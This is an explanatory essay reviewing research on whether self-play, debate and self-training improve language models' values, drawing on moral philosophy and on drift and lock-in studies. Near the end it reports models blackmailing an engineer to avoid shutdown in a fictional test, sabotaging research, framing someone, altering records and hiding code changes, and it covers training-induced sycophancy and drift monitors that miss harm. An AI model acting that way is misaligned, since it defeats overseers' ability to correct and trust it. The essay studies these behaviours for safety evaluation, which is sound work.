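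1. Gemini 3 Pro wrote 1,100 dilemmas, from who should get a hospital's last ventilator to what to do about a colleague who takes credit for shared ideas.
2. The two copies received opposed personas, drawn from 25 pairs. In one pair, the first persona wants to spend as little as possible and the second wants the best materials.
3. The copies talked for up to seven rounds. After each round, GPT-4o-mini decided whether they had agreed on one concrete plan.
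4. If they had, one copy wrote up the plan and GPT-4o-mini scored it from 0 to 5 for Collective Agency. If they hadn't, the reward was zero.
5. Training compared eight negotiations over the same dilemma and made the dialogue in the better ones more likely.

At each step, only one copy learned, and the other was a frozen copy of the current model. All the rewards came from GPT-4o-mini, so the training depended on an outside model.

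GPT-5.2 then compared the models' answers to 100 new dilemmas and chose the one that resolved the conflict better. The researchers excluded cases in which its choice depended on the order of the answers. They tested the models in two ways, by always taking the most likely next word and by sampling words at random according to their probabilities:

| First model against second | First model's win rate, most likely words | First model's win rate, random sampling |
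|---|---|---|
| Trained by negotiation, original | 57.1% | 63.0% |
| Trained by negotiation, trained by self-judging | 67.7% | 72.8% |
| Trained by self-judging, original | 39.8% | 41.8% |

The bottom row shows a weakness in the team's earlier method, self-judging, which improved the model's answers by the standard of Collective Agency but made them worse at settling disputes. The researchers found that the model often proposed plans that fitted the value but were impractical. Training by negotiation avoided this problem and left general skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, about the same.

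The gain over the original model is less certain. The 57.1% figure has a standard deviation of almost 10 points across three runs. The negotiating model was also trained on dilemmas like those in the test, while the self-judging model was trained on tasks such as planning a family holiday. Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not separate the effect of negotiating from that of training on more dilemmas. On open-ended questions that involved no negotiation, the self-judging model still won about 60% of comparisons for Collective Agency.

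### How much agreement between copies proves

When two people with opposed interests accept a plan, their agreement is some evidence that the plan treats both fairly, because either could have refused. A player who gave in scored fewer points in the 2017 game about dividing books, hats and balls, but in *Learning to Negotiate*, a copy that gave up its persona's aim lost nothing as long as the final plan scored well. The copies had also learned the same ideas about what a reasonable settlement looks like. Their agreement is therefore closer to one person imagining both sides of a dispute than to two parties consenting.

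The copies also agreed too often for agreement to be informative. They reached a deal in about 91% of the test negotiations before training and 97% after. If they accepted 97% of good plans and 90% of bad ones, and half of all plans were good, agreement would raise the chance that a plan is good from 50% to only 52%. Failure to agree would lower it to 23%. Disagreement is more informative in this example, but the training teaches the copies to avoid it.

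Many of the personas had little at stake. One pair disagreed about whether to present the answer as a business memo or a friendly conversation. Even the pair that agreed least often, where one side wanted perfect order and the other an element of chaos, agreed 82.5% of the time. Anantaprayoon and colleagues suggest using personas based on real, opposed interests.

Discussion can also change the values copies express. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025), models rated moral dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies, which discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to agree. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help several others, all six models rated the harm as more acceptable in groups, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Overall, the odds of a higher rating rose by about 80%. Ratings of indirect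 harm, such as pulling a switch that kills one person to save many, did not change significantly.

Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because they give more weight to consequences. The models shifted for different reasons. Some became less sensitive to moral rules, and others became more impartial between strangers and people they knew. Philosophers who want to maximise total welfare might call this progress, while those who think it wrong to use a person as a means would call it a decline, and the copies' agreement doesn't help to decide who is right.

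Where correct answers exist, agreement between copies can make judgements worse. In the 2026 debate study, Carro and colleagues had panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges discuss their verdicts. When the panel had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Judges in the minority changed their answers 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. When the panel did not have to agree, minority judges who started with the right answer abandoned it more often than those who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one.

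Panels of seven judges drawn from different models did better, and discussion raised their accuracy from 58% to 64%. These judges also had different personas, so the variety of models may not fully explain the result.

Using different models doesn't guarantee a fair discussion, however. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had pairs of models assign blame in 1,000 everyday disputes from the internet forum Reddit. They chose disputes that had divided the forum's users. When both models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 almost never gave way:

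| Pair | First model changed its verdict | Second model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.1% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.6% | 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.1% | 33.3% |

GPT-4.1 initially cleared the person who had posted the story in about 80% of cases, far more often than the other two models did. Because it tended to keep its verdicts, it pulled the joint verdicts towards leniency. But when the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 tended to follow the verdicts the others had already given. Developers who trained on the agreed verdicts would therefore be rewarding views that had prevailed partly because of the format.

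### Does rewarding agreement favour bland answers?

A reward of zero for failing to agree favors cautious proposals. Suppose a cautious plan is always accepted and scores 4, while a bolder plan would score 5 but might prevent agreement. Proposing the bolder plan earns more on average only if the risk of failure is below 20%.

In practice this pressure was probably mild, because only about 3% of the training negotiations failed. GPT-4o-mini was also instructed not to count vague principles, grudging surrender or agreeing to disagree as an agreement. When scoring a plan, it was instructed to reward "synthesis", in which everyone gains, over compromise, in which everyone loses a little.

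These instructions also risk teaching the model to deny that a conflict involves any real loss. The rubric gives 2 points out of 5 to a plan that advances one aspect of Collective Agency while constraining others. A statement that one side has to lose would therefore earn little, even if it were true. A copy that held out for the right principle and never reached a deal would earn nothing.

GPT-4o-mini's scores were also a poor guide to what a stronger judge would prefer. When GPT-5.2 scored 100 of the plans with the same rubric, the two models gave the same score only 28% of the time, and their scores had a correlation of 0.24. GPT-5.2 matched its own earlier scores 91% of the time, so its inconsistency did not cause the disagreement. On average, it did give higher scores to the plans that GPT-4o-mini preferred, but the difference was small between plans GPT-4o-mini rated 4 and 5, which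 were most of them. GPT-5.2 gave those plans average scores of 3.42 and 3.58, respectively.

After training, the copies reached agreement in fewer rounds. Anantaprayoon and colleagues warn that this may be a sign of "premature compromise", and one of their examples suggests their concern is justified. In that example, a client tells a therapist about a serious crime for which an innocent person is in prison, and the therapist must decide whether to report the client. One copy had to protect confidentiality and the other had to pursue justice for the prisoner.

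The copies agreed that the therapist should guide the client towards confessing voluntarily. According to the trained model's final answer, this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". But the client may refuse, and the answer includes no plan for that case. GPT-5.2 still preferred this answer to the original model's, which it criticised for overpromising exoneration.

The copy that was supposed to pursue justice proposed the voluntary confession itself, in its first message. It did not ask what would happen if the prisoner refused, though a real advocate probably would have.

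## How could anyone tell better values from more settled ones?

GPT-5.2 rated the trained model's plan for the therapist as better, but a lawyer for the innocent prisoner might have rated it as worse. To settle that disagreement, a developer first needs to say what makes one set of values better than another. Philosophers have offered four main accounts: better values are those that match moral facts, that people would keep after careful reflection, that people would want if they knew more, or that result from a fair procedure.

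### Moral facts

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If so, a model's values improve when more of its moral beliefs are true. Realism explains how a whole society can be confident, consistent and wrong, as slave-owning societies were. It would also give a self-play loop an ideal thing to measure, the error rate of the model's moral beliefs.

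It is hard to find correct moral answers to check a model's values against. Carl Knight's *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* argues that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, which leaves little choice but to appeal to human judgement. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia-style article on an alignment proposal, imagines two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron but accept that experiments are a good way to decide. Two realists who disagree about what to tell the novelist have no such experiment. They could measure how often the model's verdicts rest on false claims, such as that publishers often buy books like this one, but even with the facts right, they would still need judgement to say which verdict is true.

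### Reflective equilibrium

In 1971, the political philosopher John Rawls described a method for refining judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that it begins with *considered judgements*, which people make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer. They then look for principles that would explain those judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they may revise either, and the process ends when the principles and judgements agree.

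For example, someone might be sure that the novelist should hear the truth and equally sure that nobody should tell a dying author her last book failed. The principle "always give an honest assessment" fits only the novelist's case. That person could narrow the principle to assessments the writer can still use, or accept that the dying author should hear the truth too.

In a *narrow* equilibrium, the principles mostly make a person's starting judgements more consistent. A *wide* equilibrium also draws on rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and theories from fields such as psychology and economics. It may overturn those judgements completely.

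A self-play loop could measure how many of a model's verdicts follow from its stated principles, and how many rival principles it considered. It could not determine which judgements the model should start from. Rawls suggested discarding judgements that a person holds with little confidence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels a faint, uncertain pull towards equality. Rawls's rule would discard that person's most promising judgements and keep the far-right ones. Training a model to favour its preferred answers even more strongly could likewise remove its better judgements.

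### What people would want if they knew more

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky opens his proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), with a thought experiment. A man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred chooses A, though in another sense he wants B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of wanting Fred's *volition*.

Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on what humanity would wish for if we "knew more, thought faster", and had become more like the people we wish we were. The AI would act only where these idealised wishes agree. A strong, settled wish held by 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%, so this isn't a majority vote. According to Arbital, the proposal is far too difficult for anyone's first attempt at building a superintelligence.

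The idea is still useful as a standard because it separates good reasons for changing one's mind from bad ones. As Arbital puts it, "not every change is an improvement". A change counts as progress if it comes from learning facts, considering more arguments, or understanding oneself better. Developers could measure a modest version of this by giving some writers candid replies and others flattering ones, then asking each writer, after publishers have answered, which kind of reply they wish they had received.

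Such a study covers only what Yudkowsky calls a short *distance*, meaning a volition that people would readily accept if someone explained it. At a long distance, people would find their own idealised wishes incomprehensible, so they couldn't confirm the result. Someone also has to define how the idealising works, and Yudkowsky concedes that different reasonable definitions might lead to different "self-consistent attractors", meaning sets of values that the people holding them would approve of. He advises people helping one another to stop at the point where a friend would readily agree. A model goes past that point if it overrides the novelist's stated wishes because "you would thank me if you understood".

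### A fair procedure

Rawls also gave the best-known account of fairness as a procedure, in *A Theory of Justice*. He imagined people choosing the rules of their society from an *original position*, where nobody knows their own wealth, talents or social position. On his account, the rules they would choose are just because nobody could tilt them in their own favour. In *Justice As Fairness*, Rawls (1985) wanted this account to avoid "claims to universal truth", so it does not depend on moral realism.

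It is easier to check whether a procedure is fair than whether a moral claim is true. Two copies of a model could each represent a patient who needs a hospital's last ventilator, negotiate over who gets it, then swap patients and negotiate again. If the same patient gets the ventilator both times, the result doesn't depend on which copy argued for which patient. Developers could also check that both sides had equal time and that neither could gain by threatening to walk out.

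But somebody has to choose the procedure. When GPT-4.1 argued with other models, small details of format determined whose moral verdict prevailed, and giving each side equal speaking time doesn't show which format is fair. Rawls writes in *A Theory of Justice* that the original position is set up "so as to lead to a certain conception of justice". He thinks people should accept such a device only if it fits their judgements in a wide reflective equilibrium, so the choice of procedure still depends on judgement.

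### Consistent values that contradict each other

Checking whether a model's values fit together requires no judgement, unlike the four accounts, but it can't tell better values from worse ones. Suppose a model ranks replies consistently, so that A beats B, B beats C, and A beats C. If every comparison is reversed, C beats B, B beats A, and C beats A, which is just as consistent. A test that looks only for contradictions would find none in either ranking, although the two disagree about every pair.

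Measures of agreement have the same blind spot. If a model gives the novelist a candid reply with probability $p$ and a flattering one otherwise, two separate replies match with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

They match 52% of the time at 60% candour, and 90.5% of the time at both 95% and 5% candour.

Adding principles doesn't show which model has better values. One model might put honesty before comfort for the novelist, the amateur singer and the founder with a bad business plan, while another puts comfort first for all three. Each model's principle would explain all of its own verdicts and imply that the other's are mistakes.

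Consistency is still worth checking because two contradictory verdicts can't both be right, though the check can expose an error without showing which verdict to keep. The philosopher Catherine Elgin adds, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that beliefs may support one another only because the thinker has ignored whatever doesn't fit. She therefore gives some weight to the judgements a person starts with, to anchor the system to something outside it. A language model's starting judgements come from its training data, so how well they serve as an anchor depends on where in training the model learned them.

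### When a model's values are set

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured how the stances of Llama and Qwen models changed during training. The researchers adapted 550 questions on 11 disputed topics, such as immigration and abortion, from an existing collection of prompts by people in 75 countries. At many points in training, a model answered each question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or took no side, and two of the researchers agreed with its labels on 92% of a sample. The *drift* between two points in training is the change in a stance's average probability.

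Most of the change in the models' stances came early, in supervised fine-tuning. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the share of its answers on immigration that were neutral rose by 38 percentage points and was close to its peak after 9% of the training steps. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, became 15 points more supportive of immigration and hardly more neutral. Each shift matched the training data, since 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so these models picked up political stances that nobody had set out to teach.

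Standard preference training then changed much less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually differ in style and rarely in values. They call the drift minimal, which is a little strong, because with one algorithm support for action on climate change rose by 27 points and support for immigration by 18, more than the effect of Alpaca.

To test preference training on clearer data, researchers had a larger model write a supporting and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. They trained some models to prefer support and others to prefer opposition. PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, barely changed the Llama model's stance on immigration in either direction, probably because of its KL penalty. DPO raised support by 53 points when support was the preferred answer. When opposition was preferred, the model moved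 only partway towards it, and opposition did not become its main stance.

Preference training therefore strengthened an existing leaning more easily than it reversed one. This is partly arithmetic, since in a choice between two stances, one that starts at 10% needs its odds multiplied by nine to reach 50%. As a result, preference training can strengthen a view that a model happened to pick up from Alpaca, and its developers may wrongly attribute the result to human feedback.

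The pattern may hold in much larger models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), a Google DeepMind team applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models closely matched the finished products on tests of safety, alignment and cheating. The team does not extend the finding to other companies' models. A follow-up post by Google DeepMind reports that filtering the fine-tuning examples to remove unwanted traits often works surprisingly poorly.

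### When people's judgements move too

Every account that relies on human judgement assumes that the judgement is independent of the model. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, study what happens when it isn't. People learn opinions from a chatbot, developers train the next chatbot on what people say, and both sides treat the repeated opinions as new evidence.

In their mathematical model, $n$ users and one AI try to estimate a number $\mu$. Each of them keeps collecting noisy measurements. The AI also learns from the users' stated beliefs, giving them a weight of $\lambda_1$, and the users learn from the AI's, giving them a weight of $\lambda_2$. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own, and 0 means ignoring it. Write $q_t$ for the AI's confidence at step $t$. Two steps later, its belief has gone out to the users and come back, so

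$$q_{t+2} = \text{confidence from measurements} + n\lambda_1\lambda_2\,q_t.$$

If $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$ is below 1, the echo fades and everyone's belief converges to $\mu$. If it is above 1, the echo multiplies on every round trip while measurements add confidence only at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything measured later. With 100 users, raising both weights from 0.09 to 0.11 moves $n\lambda_1\lambda_2$ from 0.81 to 1.21, past the threshold.

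Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the probability of settling on the exact truth is zero. The theorem doesn't give the size of the error, which could be small. It also assumes that a true $\mu$ exists. If there are no moral facts, the same loop would still make people's values more uniform and more confident, but it wouldn't make sense to call those values false. Having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in, because people tend to trust each member of a crowd less than they trust a friend.

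The researchers also used GPT-4.1-Nano to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person held an opinion on a topic from the internet forum r/ChangeMyView and consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which drew its views from the group. On all four topics, opinions started out spread apart and ended up bunched near one extreme, even though no new evidence entered the discussion. Because one model played everyone, its tendencies shaped every opinion, and real people might converge more slowly or not at all.

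For real data, they again used WildChat, this time looking at what users wrote in about 838,000 conversations over a year. They picked out concepts about morality, politics or religion and measured how varied these were. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards at each of three dates when the site switched to a newer GPT version, though the third result depended on the measure of variety. An analysis of the most active users gave results in the same direction under all six measures, but only two were statistically significant.

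Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and don't know why the drops occurred. Their measure also records only which subjects people raise, not what they believe about them, so two users who argue opposite sides of abortion could count as similar. The mathematical model is therefore stronger than the evidence that chatbots already behave this way. Still, the model is enough to show that asking people is not automatically an outside check. If writers get used to praise from a chatbot, they may start to rate flattering replies higher, and the next preference model will learn that from them.

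### When the test improves and the values don't

A developer who distrusts general opinion might write a specific behavioural test and train the model to pass it. Anthropic tried this after finding that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4, and scored the resulting models on three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

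| Training data | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour in the three scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with answers that also reason about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About the same as with 85 million |

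The last two rows look equally successful on these scores, but they differed in a separate automated audit that covered many other situations. Training on the advice data, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only helps, reduced misbehaviour in the audit, while training on scenarios like the test did not. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on test-like scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

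Claude produced the advice data by writing users' questions, answering them, and then rewriting its answers to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%. So a model can supply most of its own training material and still change its behaviour a lot, provided that it checks its drafts against something people wrote. When the researchers used Anthropic's preference model to choose among the test-like examples, the result was worse than the 15% in the table. They think this model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging good behaviour in such situations.

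These results show movement towards Anthropic's standard, as measured by Anthropic's tools. Kutasov and colleagues say their audits can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they haven't tried, and a later study on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog supports this. In a wider range of simulated workplaces, frontier models altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript.

### Distance from the starting model

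Instead of writing ever more tests, developers could measure how far a model has moved and stop it before it goes too far. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, built a *Goal Drift Index* for this purpose:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{words}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}}.$$

Each $\Delta$ compares the current answers with those of the starting model. The structure $\Delta$ covers features such as length and lists, and the distribution $\Delta$ compares whole batches of answers. The researchers chose the weights to match human labels of which answers had drifted substantially, whether for better or worse.

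Qwen3-8B then revised its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. Its score rose from 0.67 to 0.80 on programming, from 0.69 to 0.81 on mathematics and from 0.68 to 0.70 on truthfulness. Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below the alarm threshold of 0.44, and did not reveal the harm that separate checks for specific faults found. On the truthfulness tasks, those checks found 170 rule violations, 91 of which were fabrications.

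The novelist example shows why distance doesn't reliably indicate harm. As with S-SPPO, a text encoder may hardly distinguish "your book is ready" from "your book is not ready". At a similarity of 0.95, the term for meaning adds only about 0.01 to the index. Turning the same advice into a list and doubling every structural feature adds 0.21, almost half the threshold. A flattering model that becomes more consistent in its flattery would score as stable, while one that became candid would move towards the alarm. Sahoo and colleagues concede that their detectors may not reveal misalignment already present in the starting model.

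The experiment also doesn't show how much the monitoring helped, because there was no run without it for comparison. The model improved its answers through new prompts, not retraining, and the feedback drew on reference solutions. The paper also gives the share of tasks that converged as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another, so its stability figures need to be read with care. Developers can still use drift as a sign that something changed, but they then have to find out what.

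### A practical test

A better test of whether self-play improves values would combine four checks. Evaluators would still have to state a standard first, but together the checks would make it harder to mistake a model's confidence in its values for an improvement in them.

Developers would prepare several copies of a model that differ in how often they are candid, then give them all the same training. The table shows how two rounds would change candour under three invented rules. Under the first, the reward is the model's own log-probability, and each round squares the odds of candour. Under the other two, each round triples the odds of the reply an outside judge prefers.

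| Candour at the start | Rewarded by its own probability | Judge favours candour | Judge favours flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 69% | 3% |
| 40% | 16% | 86% | 7% |
| 60% | 84% | 93% | 14% |
| 80% | 99.6% | 97% | 31% |

Under the self-reward, the copies end up further apart than they began, as expected if training entrenches their starting preferences. Under either judge, they end up closer together, so training can override a starting preference, but they converge just as much when the judge is wrong.

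Researchers have tried parts of this. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on different documents about their intended values and then gave them identical fine-tuning. Two such models could still end up with different values. In Self-RedTeam, by contrast, a Llama model stripped of its safety training regained much of its safety through self-play. A full trial would run the same self-play method from many starting points and measure values beyond harmlessness.

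**The audit should cover what the loop never saw.** Its content has to be independent of the training, as well as its questions. Norman Daniels sets a similar rule for reflective equilibrium, requiring that the background theories supporting a moral principle not rest on the same judgements as the principle, because they would then add no new support. If the judge that supplied the reward also scores the audit, the audit mostly repeats the judgements used in training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri et al., 2026) recommends continuous automated evaluation to guide each round of training. That may make a loop more efficient, but an evaluation that guides training can't also serve as the outside check.

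Audits should also cover values that nobody was trying to change. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train models towards one value at a time, such as empathy or privacy. Training on each of the 15 values, including honesty, made the models' language more human-like and the models more validating and sycophantic. Someone who trained a model to be honest with novelists and tested only its honesty could miss that it had also become more sycophantic.

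Anthropic's work shows that separate audits can catch what a narrow test misses. But an audit becomes less reliable as developers use it to compare more training recipes. If they try 20 ineffective recipes, and each has a 5% chance of passing the audit by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Developers therefore need to keep some audits unused until they have settled on a recipe.

**People outside the loop should judge the replies.** They should not know which model wrote each reply, and their own views should not come from that model. Developers could recruit one group that uses the chatbot often and another that doesn't. If approval rises only among the regular users, the model may be changing their standards instead of meeting them. Regular users might also understand the tool better, so a randomised trial would be more convincing. Qiu and colleagues suggest one that academics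 could run without a lab's help, using a browser extension that alters what a chatbot shows to some users.

People have served as outside judges in several experiments on debate and self-rewarding, mostly in single sessions. Those sessions can show whether people prefer the new answers, but not whether months of use have changed their preferences.

Developers would record the model's verdicts on a fixed set of dilemmas before training, then list the ones that changed afterwards and look for the cause of each change. Learning that publishers reject most books with stalled plots is a good reason for the model to stop praising the novelist's draft, but discovering that the judge likes long replies is not.

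The model's explanation may be made up afterwards, so it won't settle which reason caused the reversal. Developers could instead remove the suspected reason from the training data and train again. If the reversal disappears, the reason probably mattered. Bhatia and colleagues recorded which stances changed and when, but not why. Kutasov and colleagues came closer to identifying causes by removing steps from their data pipeline, but they tracked rates of misbehaviour, not individual preferences. Combining the two methods would take a lot of compute, because each suspected reason needs its own training run.

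The four checks can also disagree. A model trained in a slave-owning society might turn against slavery after weighing more arguments, and a panel of that society's citizens might reject the change. The record of reasons would then support the change, while the outside judges would oppose it. Showing the panel the arguments might persuade some members, which would be a short-distance extrapolation of their own values. For cases where it doesn't, Yudkowsky suggested that an idealised judgement people can't yet follow should have more power to stop an action than to order one. The model could then refuse to help catch a runaway slave, but it would need more people to agree before it tried to change the society's laws.
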